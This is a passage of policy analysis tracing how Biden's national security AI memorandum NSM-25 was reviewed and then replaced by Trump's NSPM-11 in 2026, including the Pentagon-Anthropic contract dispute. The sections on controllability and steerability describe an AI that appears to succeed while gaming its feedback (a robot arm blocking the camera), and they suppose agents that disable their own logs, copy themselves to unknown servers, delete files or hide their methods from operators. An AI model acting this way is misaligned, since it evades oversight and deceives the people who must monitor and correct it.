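Executive Order 14148, which Trump signed on 20 January 2025, revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. The list in the Federal Register text includes Executive Order 14110 but not NSM-25. Section 3(c) gave the national security adviser 45 days, until 6 March, to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued and recommend which to rescind. The adviser had to look for harm to "national security, domestic resilience, and American values", a standard vague enough to justify rescinding or keeping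 almost any memorandum.

Three days later Trump ordered another review. Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered every action officials had taken under the revoked order. That included NSM-25, whose opening section says it fulfills section 4.8 of that order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate, any of their own actions that the reviewers found to conflict with American "global AI dominance". They couldn't rescind a president's memorandum, but they could rewrite the guidance they had issued to carry it out. Until they made these changes, they had to grant "all available exemptions" from the affected rules. There is no public list of what the reviewers identified, but if they named the Framework as an obstacle, chief AI officers could have read the exemption requirement as an instruction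 to grant waivers freely.

Under the January order, officials had to look for conflicts and deal with the ones they found, and NSM-25 survived. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, overstates the order by describing it as telling officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI models.

The administration quickly rescinded another of Biden's national security memoranda, NSM-20, which had required countries receiving American weapons to promise in writing to obey international law. Michael Waltz, then the national security adviser, issued the order in February 2025, according to JNS. The Jerusalem Post's report on the repeal mentioned the review of Biden's memoranda. The administration could have rescinded NSM-25 just as easily. Either someone decided to keep it for the time being or nobody got around to rescinding it.

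The memorandum's legal status was fairly clear. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which keeps a list of these directives, an earlier president's directive generally stays in effect until someone rescinds or supersedes it. The memorandum's future was less clear. In April 2025, in the Just Security podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, the former NSC official Brianna Rosen said that it was still in place "for now". Joshua Geltzer, the NSC's legal adviser under Biden, didn't disagree, but he presumed that it was under review and thought national security AI policy was in "wait and see mode".

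In January, Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of the memorandum before he issued anything formal. Those parts could then have stayed in force without agencies following them, and outsiders might never have known.

The evidence on whether agencies felt bound by the memorandum is mixed. Trump's officials amended the intelligence agencies' AI directive for other reasons but kept its references to the memorandum. When Trump rescinded NSM-25, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". This suggests that some agencies had been following it, though the White House had a reason to exaggerate the burden when defending the repeal. The Pentagon's main AI policy of 2026, discussed below, did not mention the memorandum.

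Shaw had expected Trump to cut the provisions on bias and discrimination first, because he could easily remove them and keep the rest. He thought the testing provisions might survive because they imposed no duties on companies. He also acknowledged that the administration might find it more convenient to repeal the whole document than to choose which parts to keep, and Trump did eventually repeal all of it.

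### Thirty deadlines

The public White House text contains 30 tasks with a deadline counted from the signing. By Shaw's count the memorandum had more than 80 compulsory assignments, so most of them had no date at all. The dated ones fell due as follows:

| Due | Tasks | Including |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 | 1 | Working group on buying AI |
| 8 December 2024 | 1 | Coordination group of chief AI officers |
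| 22 January 2025 | 3 | Committee on recruiting AI specialists |
| 21 February 2025 | 4 | State Department strategy on international AI norms |
| 23 March 2025 | 2 | Minimum cybersecurity rules for AI in national security systems |
| 22 April 2025 | 10 | AISI's model tests, guidance and benchmarks; departments' own AI rules |
| 22 May 2025 | 2 | Plan for classified chemical and biological tests |
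| 21 June 2025 | 1 | Support for biosecurity tools |
| 21 July 2025 | 4 | First yearly reports to the president |
| 24 October 2025 | 1 | Report on combining agencies' AI efforts |
| 17 April 2026 | 1 | Guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer |

Only two of the 30 deadlines fell while Biden was in office. Every deadline for testing models came after Trump took office, although the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) had finished its main tests early.

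Three tasks were due by 22 January 2025, the third day of Trump's second term. One required the chief AI officers to set up a committee on recruiting AI specialists and send one of its members to a talent task force created by Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked two days earlier.

The late signing explains only part of this. If Biden had signed on 26 July 2024, when the draft was due, nine more tasks would have come due during his term. The NSA and the Energy Department would have had to be ready to test models by late November. But the ten tasks with a 180-day deadline would have come due on 22 January 2025, two days after he left office. Six-month deadlines are reasonable for this kind of work, so a president who wants to see the results has to give the orders earlier in his term.

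Trump rescinded the memorandum 49 days after its last deadline, so every dated task was already due. Outsiders can't count how many of the 30 dated tasks the agencies completed, because many of the later ones ended in a report to the White House or an internal plan.

Agencies could have submitted at most one round of the yearly reports. The next reports, from AISI, the Energy Department and seven other departments and bodies (with some overlap), were due on 21 July 2026, about six weeks after the repeal. A single report can't show whether the testing methods were improving, which was one thing the president was supposed to learn from the reports.

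### Civilian rules, the AI Action Plan and the 2026 defense act

Trump's officials replaced Biden's civilian rules well before they replaced his rules for national security. Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10, and OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, ten days late, on 3 April 2025.

The new text kept more of Biden's AI policy than Trump's language about that policy had suggested. OMB told agencies to move faster "while maintaining strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". Geltzer found a lot of continuity in the new text, including testing before deployment and firmer rules for high-impact uses. He told Rosen that it would be "a caricature" to deny that it had guardrails. Agencies must also publish their waivers for high-impact AI with a justification, according to the law firm Hunton. Biden's Framework required only a yearly public count of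 waivers.

M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems because other policies govern it, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. In April 2025 the broadest of these was the Framework. The Trump administration was therefore relying on Biden's national security rules to cover what its civilian rules left out, while Trump's staff were supposed to be deciding whether to scrap the Biden rules. Rosen thought national security agencies should potentially follow much of the civilian guidance too.

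Section 4.2(e) of the memorandum made the Framework a counterpart to M-24-10 "and any successor OMB policies", and required the two to be as consistent as possible. The deputies at the NSC could therefore have closed the gap by rewriting the Framework to match M-25-21, which would have given Trump national security rules of his own within weeks, without their having to ask him for a new order. There is no public sign that they tried.

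The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its introduction credits Trump with rescinding the Biden administration's "dangerous actions" on AI on day one, though NSM-25 was still in force. Klare reads the plan as hands-off because it described AI as a race and called for removing regulatory barriers. That reading is fair on rules for companies, but it leaves out two passages that bear directly on the memorandum's subjects.

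America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that the government work with developers to evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, would lead the evaluations, with help from agencies that have expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. This is close to what section 3.3 of NSM-25 had ordered nine months earlier.

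The other passage, on control, acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood, which makes their behavior hard to predict and the models difficult to use in defense, where lives are at stake. It recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a research program on interpretability, control and robustness. NSM-25 had made interpretability an optional research topic and had not mentioned control research. The plan denounced Biden's policy but went further than the memorandum on this point, although its recommendation was not binding and had no deadline.

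Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act required an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on the evaluation, governance and risks of advanced AI and artificial general intelligence, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. NSM-25 never mentions artificial general intelligence. The act also required a standard way of assessing the AI models the Pentagon already uses, and department-wide guidelines for buying new ones.

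Neither measure protects anyone until the officials write and apply the policy. But both measures are based on a law, so no president or defense secretary can cancel them with a memo.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The six-page AI strategy that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 is the clearest evidence that the memorandum mattered little at the Pentagon. The strategy cites Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan (Department of War, 2026). It does not mention NSM-25 or the Framework, although both were still in force, or the steering committee that Congress had created the month before.

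Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" military and ordered seven projects to set the pace. One was GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform. Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Project leaders had to show progress every month.

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told officials to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which can mean agreement between departments or, in the technical sense, a model's pursuit of the goals its developers intended. The sentence comes in a passage about adoption rates and cycle times, which fits the first meaning. But most people reading a strategy for AI models will think of the second, and nothing else in the text indicates otherwise.

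If he meant it in the technical sense, Hegseth had accepted, in general terms, a risk that NSM-25 never named. He may be right about some systems. Software that spots an incoming drone two seconds sooner can save a crew, even if it sometimes mistakes a bird for a drone. An agent that helps choose targets is a different case, but Hegseth's sentence covers both. The Framework had required agencies to weigh benefits against risks separately for each high-impact system, and Hegseth announced the result in advance.

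The rest of the strategy turns this preference into procedures. Suppliers must be able to provide the department with their latest models within 30 days of public release, which Hegseth made a "primary procurement criterion". If an intelligence unit used such a model to help classify people as suspected terrorists, the Framework would have required it to consider whether its risk assessment and data review still held, test the model in realistic conditions and retrain its analysts. The strategy did not abolish those steps, and a well-prepared unit might finish them in a month. But Hegseth ordered monthly figures on the speed of deployment, and the public text requires no comparable figures on errors or accidents, so commanders can expect their superiors to pay more attention to speed than to safety.

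Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, evaluation and certification. In a speech that month, he called such barriers "operational risks" and said "we are blowing up these barriers", Air University reported. Some barriers do deserve removal, such as a process that takes a year to approve a routine software update. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said in June that he is "all for speed", but that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

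A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly, with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". The Framework's safeguards were non-statutory because they came from the president rather than Congress. Under the Framework, however, only an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard, and the strategy does not apply the conditions that officer had to meet to the board. A defense secretary cannot override a presidential directive, so the board could not lawfully have ignored the Framework's procedure. Enforcing that procedure would have required someone to object, though, and the board's members had little reason to do so.

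The last substantive section, "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'" and requires the Pentagon's AI office to align all the department's existing AI guidance with the strategy. It does not mention human judgment or Directive 3000.09, so if this was the January memo Human Rights Watch meant, the group's claim goes beyond the public text.

The same section directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to start including "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

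### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial language model authorized for use on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Anthropic was willing to let the Pentagon use Claude for most things, but not for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It ruled out the weapons because it does not believe today's frontier models are reliable enough, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress.

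These limits rule out some uses that "any lawful use" would permit. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass a senior review, so a drone that used Claude to pick its own targets could satisfy the Pentagon's lawyers and still break Anthropic's terms. The difference is less clear for surveillance, because much of what people would call mass surveillance is already illegal. But if an agency lawfully bought phone location records from a data broker and had Claude reconstruct a year in the life of everyone in a city, Anthropic's terms would prohibit this even if the lawyers found no law against it and the Pentagon's clause therefore allowed it.

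Negotiations with Anthropic broke down in February 2026. Breaking Defense reports that the company had questioned the use of Claude to plan combat operations against Venezuela and Iran. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors from working with it.

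According to Klare, Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. There is a good argument for this, since generals answer to an elected president and to Congress, while a company's executives do not. Commanders also don't want to learn mid-operation that a supplier disapproves of what they are doing. But the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from someone else, as it soon did. The designation went well beyond that by threatening Anthropic's business with every company that sells to the military. The contract itself mattered little to Anthropic, since its $200 million ceiling was less than 1.5% of the $14 billion in yearly revenue the company was on course to earn as of that February.

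Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asked how the country gains from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. He raised the question in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays he and Nguyen wrote on the June memorandum.

The government did not behave as if Claude were dangerous. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) points out that Hegseth allowed six months for the transition while the Pentagon was reportedly relying heavily on Claude in the war with Iran. The NSA kept working with Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), and in April the White House chief of staff met Dario Amodei, partly to discuss the company's Mythos model. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove all Anthropic products from their weapons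 and control software by 1 September. Within a month they learned that they could disregard the instruction for now, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The NSA's continued interest suggests that officials objected more to the company's conditions than to its software. The danger of pulling a model out of a war overnight, rather than replacing it in stages, could explain the six months but not the NSA's interest.

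Anthropic challenged the government in two parallel lawsuits, and so far it has won one and lost one:

- In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

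On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The two decisions point in opposite directions but don't quite contradict each other, because officials can have a real security concern and also want to punish a critic. In practice, the government probably needs only one valid designation to keep the company out.

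The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Any developer that updates its models can influence them, and Hegseth's own strategy depends on suppliers delivering new versions within a month. If the ability to influence a model through updates is a security risk, the Pentagon has the same risk with all its other AI suppliers. Anthropic would differ from them in being suspected of a willingness to use that ability against the Pentagon's wishes.

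### What the Framework could have settled

The Framework was in force throughout the February dispute, and both of Anthropic's limits concerned subjects that federal rules on military and intelligence AI might be expected to cover. Neither side is publicly known to have invoked the Framework.

Even if they had, it would not have helped much, because Anthropic was asking for more than Biden's rules had provided. The Framework left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, and it restricted some kinds of monitoring but did not ban mass surveillance as such. An agency could have run the location-tracking program described above after completing the paperwork for a high-impact use.

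Section 4.1(g), a less noticed part of the memorandum, directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their policies on AI models trained on Americans' personal information, including data that anyone can buy. It also called for the Justice Department to write guidance on the constitutional questions raised by the intelligence agencies' use of AI. It set no deadline for the review or the guidance. If published, the guidance could have shown Anthropic how the government's lawyers interpreted "lawful", and the company might have found that it needed fewer or more promises.

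Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argued in his half of the essays that the standoff did not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the limits on lawful use. In NSM-25, Biden had left that decision to the executive branch, with a commitment to act carefully. That approach works only as long as suppliers and the public trust whoever is in office. The Oxford comment similarly traces the dispute to governance gaps that "predate this administration".

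The Pentagon could have offered to write the Framework's bans into Anthropic's contract. This would have added little to the Pentagon's obligations, since its officials were already supposed to follow the bans, and Anthropic would have kept those limits after Trump rescinded the Framework in June. But the offer would have conflicted with the strategy's order to keep suppliers' restrictions out of contracts. Trump's replacement memorandum later made the government's position in the dispute a standard contract term.

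Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, called for "strong, binding AI governance mechanisms for national security contexts" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). MeriTalk described bills that several Democrats had introduced by August. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for mass surveillance, for launching nuclear weapons, or for lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorization. Adam Schiff's bill would require a designated human commander to make the final decision on any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

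A law of this kind would succeed where the Framework and Anthropic's contract did not, because the Pentagon insists on "any lawful use" and Congress can change what is lawful for every supplier at once.

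## The replacement signed in June 2026

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, a little over three months after he ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 as the president's general order on military and intelligence AI and set terms for suppliers that Biden had never imposed. Its 15 addressees do not include the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute.

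### The four pillars

Section 2 of the White House text sets out four "pillars" of policy:

- Adoption: agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers" and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- Adaptation: they should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own only where security or the mission requires it.
- Assurance: the AI they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company or enemy may be able to switch it off.
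- Accountability: they may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

Much of Trump's adoption program continues Biden's. Both presidents ordered faster purchasing, more computing power and better protection for American AI companies against theft. Trump added a specific warning about distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers to copy its abilities.

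The two presidents differ more on staffing. NSM-25 required agencies to use their legal powers to bring in foreign AI experts. NSPM-11 does not mention immigration and instead requires the government's personnel office to start setting up a "Strategic Reserve" of outside experts for agencies to call on. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) predicts problems with slow security clearances, conflicts over intellectual property and higher pay at private companies.

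The White House blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". But NSM-25 had called for a wide range of AI systems, and Trump had been in office for more than a year when the Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic became a crisis.

Under the accountability pillar, responsibility follows the chain of command, which NSPM-11 defines as a succession of "individuals", so software can't be part of it. An officer who let one AI agent assign targets to a dozen others would still be answerable for what they hit, even if she couldn't follow their decisions.

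### Cancellation first, new rules later

Section 3(f) canceled NSM-25 "and associated guidance" immediately, but the rules to replace the Framework were not due until 3 September. Unlike Biden, who had issued his rules at once, Trump left defense and intelligence agencies with the broad principles of section 2 but no detailed presidential rules on AI for at least 90 days.

The size of the gap depends on whether the canceled "associated guidance" included only the White House's own guidance or also the directives that agencies had written to carry out NSM-25, such as the one Avril Haines signed for the intelligence agencies in January 2025. Section 3(e) suggests the narrower reading, since it orders agencies to update their policies once the new guidance is out, and they could hardly update policies that had already lapsed. If so, the intelligence agencies were left with a directive based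 on a Framework that the president had canceled.

NSPM-11 has 11 deadlines in its public text:

| Due | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defense secretary |
| 3 September 2026 | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, OMB |
| 3 September 2026 | Issue a classified annex | Not stated |
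| 3 September 2026 | Plan computing facilities, including an AI test range | White House science adviser, OMB |
| 3 October 2026 | Update purchasing so that new models arrive faster | Pentagon, intelligence agencies |
| 3 October 2026 | Form partnerships with companies to protect their AI | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence, NSA |
| 3 October 2026 | Start exchanging data and models between agencies | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence, NSA |
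| 3 October 2026 | Start setting up the reserve of outside experts | Office of Personnel Management |
| 3 October 2026 | Introduce an AI training curriculum | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence |
| 3 October 2026 | Write a joint strategy on AI risk and baseline security practices | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence, NSA |
| 3 October 2026 | Submit standard methods for testing AI systems | Pentagon through the NSA, Director of National Intelligence |

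Biden's memorandum spread 30 deadlines over 18 months, and 28 of them fell in Trump's term. The deadlines in Trump's replacement all fell within four months, with more than two years left in his term, so he could check whether officials had done the work.

### NSM-25 and NSPM-11 compared

| Subject | NSM-25 and the Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | AISI, the NSA and the Energy Department test companies' models for dangerous abilities; agencies test what they use | The Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence write methods for testing what agencies use |
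| Banned uses | Nine specific bans | Censorship, embedding ideological bias, unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Safeguards before use | Risk assessment, data review and realistic testing for high-impact uses | Testing and security measures for all systems, with details to follow |
| Waivers | Excuse an agency from a safeguard for up to a year | Excuse an agency from ending a contract for up to a year |
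| Public reporting | Yearly count of waivers, and unclassified parts of oversight reports | None required |
| International norms | A strategy to promote shared norms | A strategy to work with allies against threats from foreign AI |
| Power over suppliers | Voluntary cooperation | Suppliers may not be able to disable systems, and can lose contracts |

In an essay for CFR, Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, describes the change in testing as a move "in-house". He contrasts Biden's voluntary tests at NIST, a civilian body, with Trump's decision to make assurance a term of the contract. But NSM-25 also required agencies to judge for themselves whether a model was fit for their work. NSPM-11 adds common methods for these judgments. It does not order tests of new models for dangerous abilities.

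The executive order of 2 June covers hacking ability. Neither directive replaced NSM-25's orders to test how models might contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. CAISI and the Energy Department can continue these tests, but no presidential order now requires the Energy Department to be able to finish a first nuclear evaluation within 30 days.

Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in government, reported surprise at the Commerce Department's small role. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* suggests that the Energy Department's laboratories could take over some of CAISI's work because they have classified facilities and weapons scientists. OpenAI and others in the industry wanted CAISI to keep that work.

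Trump's list of banned AI uses is much shorter than Biden's, but its ban on censorship is broader. The Framework forbade agencies to suppress free speech "unlawfully", while NSPM-11 bans censorship without that qualification. Its ban on unlawful surveillance mostly repeats existing law. NSPM-11 also drops several of the Framework's limits that went beyond the law, including those on detecting people's emotions and on inferring their religion or politics from a face scan.

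Small Wars Journal ranks these commitments among the clearest on civil liberties in any American AI policy, but adds that they come with no oversight body or reporting duty. The praise seems too generous, because NSPM-11 does not define "ideological bias". Officials might disagree, for example, about whether a model that declines to say who started a war is neutral or slanted.

NSPM-11's safeguards cover more systems than the Framework's did. Section 2(c) applies to "all AI technologies adopted", while the Framework's safeguards applied mainly to high-impact uses. However, section 2(c) requires agencies to assure that these systems are "designed to be" reliable and controllable, which is easier to show than that they are reliable and controllable in practice. The Framework also barred agencies from using a high-impact system that had not passed a realistic test. NSPM-11 has no such rule,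 although the new governance policy could add one.

Waivers in Trump's NSPM-11 serve almost the opposite purpose to those in Biden's Framework, which excused agencies from safeguards. Under section 3(b) of NSPM-11, the head of an agency can excuse it from the duty to drop an uncooperative supplier. The agency head must report the exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days and can't delegate the report. NSPM-11 provides no waiver for skipping tests because it doesn't specify which tests are compulsory.

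**International norms.** Biden's third objective, an international framework for governing AI, has no counterpart in NSPM-11. The State Department's only task is to produce a strategy for sharing findings about foreign AI with allies. The Director of National Intelligence must collect those findings, including on foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. That covers clearly useful intelligence, such as how China's army controls its drones, but it might also cover an ally's AI safety law if the law counts as a threat to competitiveness. Biden's diplomats would more likely have tried to negotiate over such a law.

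### Controllability and steerability

NSPM-11 defines two qualities that do not appear in NSM-25. One is controllability, which means that people can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed". An agent that switched off its own logs or copied itself to unknown servers would not be controllable, because it would be hard to monitor or correct.

The definition does not specify how quickly people must be able to act. If an agent sends thousands of commands a minute, an engineer who reads the logs the next morning can still take corrective action, but only after the damage is done. The definition also doesn't mention an off switch. Nguyen's summary of the standard, that a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong", is stricter than the text Trump signed.

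Steerability, which is close to what researchers call alignment, means that people can "shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue a given set of objectives". The word "internal" makes this a demanding standard, as an experiment described by CNAS (2026) shows. Researchers trained a robot arm to grasp objects by having people watch it through a camera and give feedback. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. A tester judging by the camera image would have called the arm steerable, even though it was not pursuing its trainers' objective.

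Tests of steerability therefore have to examine why a system appears to succeed. That is difficult with frontier models, as Trump's AI Action Plan had acknowledged.

Section 5(d) orders agencies to prioritize research on both qualities, along with reliability and robustness. NSM-25 left this research optional. The new memorandum requires it but sets no budget or deadline. Horizon thinks DARPA may take up the work, perhaps building on AI Forge, an initiative it runs with the National Science Foundation.

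*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, had already proposed a roadmap for testing whether models are reliable and "governable". The roadmap included roles for NIST and CAISI as well as the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but NSPM-11 leaves out NIST and CAISI.

For systems that agencies use, NSPM-11 addresses loss of control more directly than NSM-25 did. It names the qualities that a runaway system lacks and requires every system an agency adopts to have them. Trump's officials may not have been thinking of runaway systems, however. The sentence after this requirement in section 2(c) is about companies that might switch a system off, and Nguyen takes "steerable" to mean steerable "to the commander's intent".

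NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including malfunctions and attacks. This might not cover an agent that did its job well while hiding its methods from its operators. The public text never uses the term after defining it, so the definition may matter only in the classified annex.

Obedience and control overlap considerably. An officer has ordinary military reasons to want a drone to follow her orders, and a drone that follows them is not out of control. But a perfectly steerable system would also carry out reckless orders. The phrase "a given set of objectives" does not specify who sets the objectives.

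The standard also applies only to AI that agencies adopt, so it did not cover the British test of July 2026 or Claude's unintended actions on government websites. NSM-25's testing orders had gaps, but they had covered companies' unreleased models.

### The ban on disabling or altering systems

Section 2(c) also orders agencies to ensure that no company or enemy can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American personnel depend on. There is an exception for actions taken with government "knowledge and approval", but the grammar leaves it unclear whether this covers only modifications or also switching a system off. In the White House fact sheet, it covers both. That reading is more practical, because otherwise a company could not shut down its own faulty product even if the Pentagon asked it to.

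The ban concerns what a company is able to do, which a contract alone can't change. If a model runs in its developer's data center, the developer's engineers can stop it even if the company has signed a contract promising not to. NSPM-11 allows "contractual clauses or other means", so agencies may rely on a promise alone. To remove the ability, an agency would have to run the model on its own computers, as Los Alamos National Laboratory does with OpenAI's models.

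There are good reasons for the ban. A commander who relies on AI to track incoming missiles can't lose it over a contract dispute. If the company kept an off switch at its offices, a foreign hacker who broke into the company might also be able to use it.

Section 2(c) of the replacement also requires someone in the government to know about and approve any material change to a model. Otherwise, a developer could change a model's behavior with a new version, and an agency that tested the old one might not notice. The requirement will be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of their release, unless the approvals become a formality.

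But the ban can also remove a safeguard. Suppose a developer discovers from its commercial customers that the latest version of its model has started deleting files it was told to keep. The developer can withdraw that version from those customers within minutes. If soldiers depend on the same version, the developer must first tell the government and wait for permission to withdraw it from them, and NSPM-11 sets no deadline for an answer.

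NSPM-11 also has no equivalent of NSM-25's procedures for sharing warnings about contractors' unsafe AI. It encourages companies and agencies to exchange "threat intelligence", but that normally means information about attackers, not about failures such as a model deleting files by itself.

The agencies should have their own off switch, because their systems must be controllable. But they have to notice a problem before they can use the switch, and in the British test that took three days. A developer that sees problems from thousands of customers may notice a fault before any single customer does.

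A company's ability to cut off service was also a check on the government. If an agency used a model to spy illegally on protesters, the developer could once have cut off the agency's access. The developer can still complain, go to court or decline to renew the contract. Executives are a poor substitute for judges, and on a classified network they would often not know what their model was doing. But their ability to intervene matters more when the internal safeguards the Framework required are gone too.

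NSPM-11 does not forbid contract clauses for emergencies, and agencies could use one to recover most of the lost protection. The clause might require the developer to send any serious warning to a duty officer, who would decide within an hour whether to suspend the system.

### Ending suppliers' contracts

Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. They can do so "for default", meaning the company has failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by selling its model through another company's software.

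Breaking Defense interprets the target as any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. That is probably the intention, but section 2 never mentions companies' usage policies or repeats Hegseth's phrase "any lawful use". A developer whose contract ruled out autonomous weapons could argue that a written condition does not give it the ability to "prevent use", particularly if it had no technical means of enforcing that condition. The agency might reply that a threat to sue has much the same effect.

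The order to end contracts could also improve safety. Section 2 requires AI to be reliable and controllable, so an agency could in principle drop a supplier whose AI agents kept ignoring their instructions. The fact sheet omits the order, and NSM-25 had no comparable penalty.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general, saw "no other interpretation" of the supplier rules than that they were about the fight with Anthropic. He thought they came too late to affect the lawsuits, but that if the government lost, it might use them for a "do-over" and cancel Anthropic's contracts again on the new grounds. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, considered this a long shot. She thought the White House was preparing for its next dispute, whichever company that involved, and trying to end its dependence on single suppliers.

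Tillipman also pointed out that the policy would have to reach companies contract by contract. "I’m waiting to see what that looks like in a clause," she told Breaking Defense. The law firm Crowell likewise expects the four pillars to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

The waivers allow for exceptions such as the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Breaking Defense. Section 3(b) lists operational needs, testing and the sharing of threat intelligence as possible grounds. The government can therefore declare a company unfit to supply it and still use the company's best product under a waiver. A waiver lasts up to a year, and NSPM-11 does not address renewal.

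### Continuity, repeal or caution

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. In his CFR essay, he praised it for keeping commanders responsible for what AI does, as experts from both parties had recommended for years, but he had doubts about whether this White House would follow it. Shanahan did not see "a dramatic break" either.

The repeal changed more for the intelligence agencies than for the Pentagon. The Pentagon still had Directive 3000.09, but the Framework was the main set of rules for agencies that sort intercepted messages or draw up watchlists, so losing it was a large change for them.

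Four days after the signing, EPIC complained that NSPM-11 had removed the Framework's guardrails without providing comparable ones, and that it directed agencies to respect people's rights without explaining how. The complaint was slightly premature, since the governance policy was still to come. But Trump chose to cancel the Framework without waiting for that policy.

EPIC also objected to NSPM-11's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. A presidential memorandum can't take those rights away, and NSPM-11 must be carried out "consistent with applicable law". But an official who used its wording as a checklist might check a program's effects on citizens and overlook a permanent resident whose messages were in the same database.

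In September, Klare reached nearly the opposite conclusion, reading NSPM-11 and the executive order of 2 June as a more cautious turn because they required testing and limited surveillance. The causes he named included Mythos's hacking ability, the quarrel with Anthropic, and evidence that advanced models had got around restrictions set by their programmers.

Klare and EPIC disagree partly because EPIC compared NSPM-11 with Biden's far more detailed Framework, while Klare compared it with Trump's first AI orders, which were mostly about removing obstacles. But Klare may have overstated the change from those orders. Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan had already called for testing frontier models, and the opening of NSPM-11 criticizes "undue bureaucracy" without mentioning models that misbehave.

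The White House described the change as a repeal of "ideological mandates". It did not name any, but it may have meant the Framework's ban on unlawful discrimination and its checks for bias. Bias checks also have a practical use, because a model that misidentifies members of one group more often than others is worse at finding spies.

Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Nguyen wanted Congress to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and to fund independent evaluation. NSPM-11 does not require agencies to have their systems independently evaluated, which the Framework had required where practicable.

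### What had appeared by December 2026

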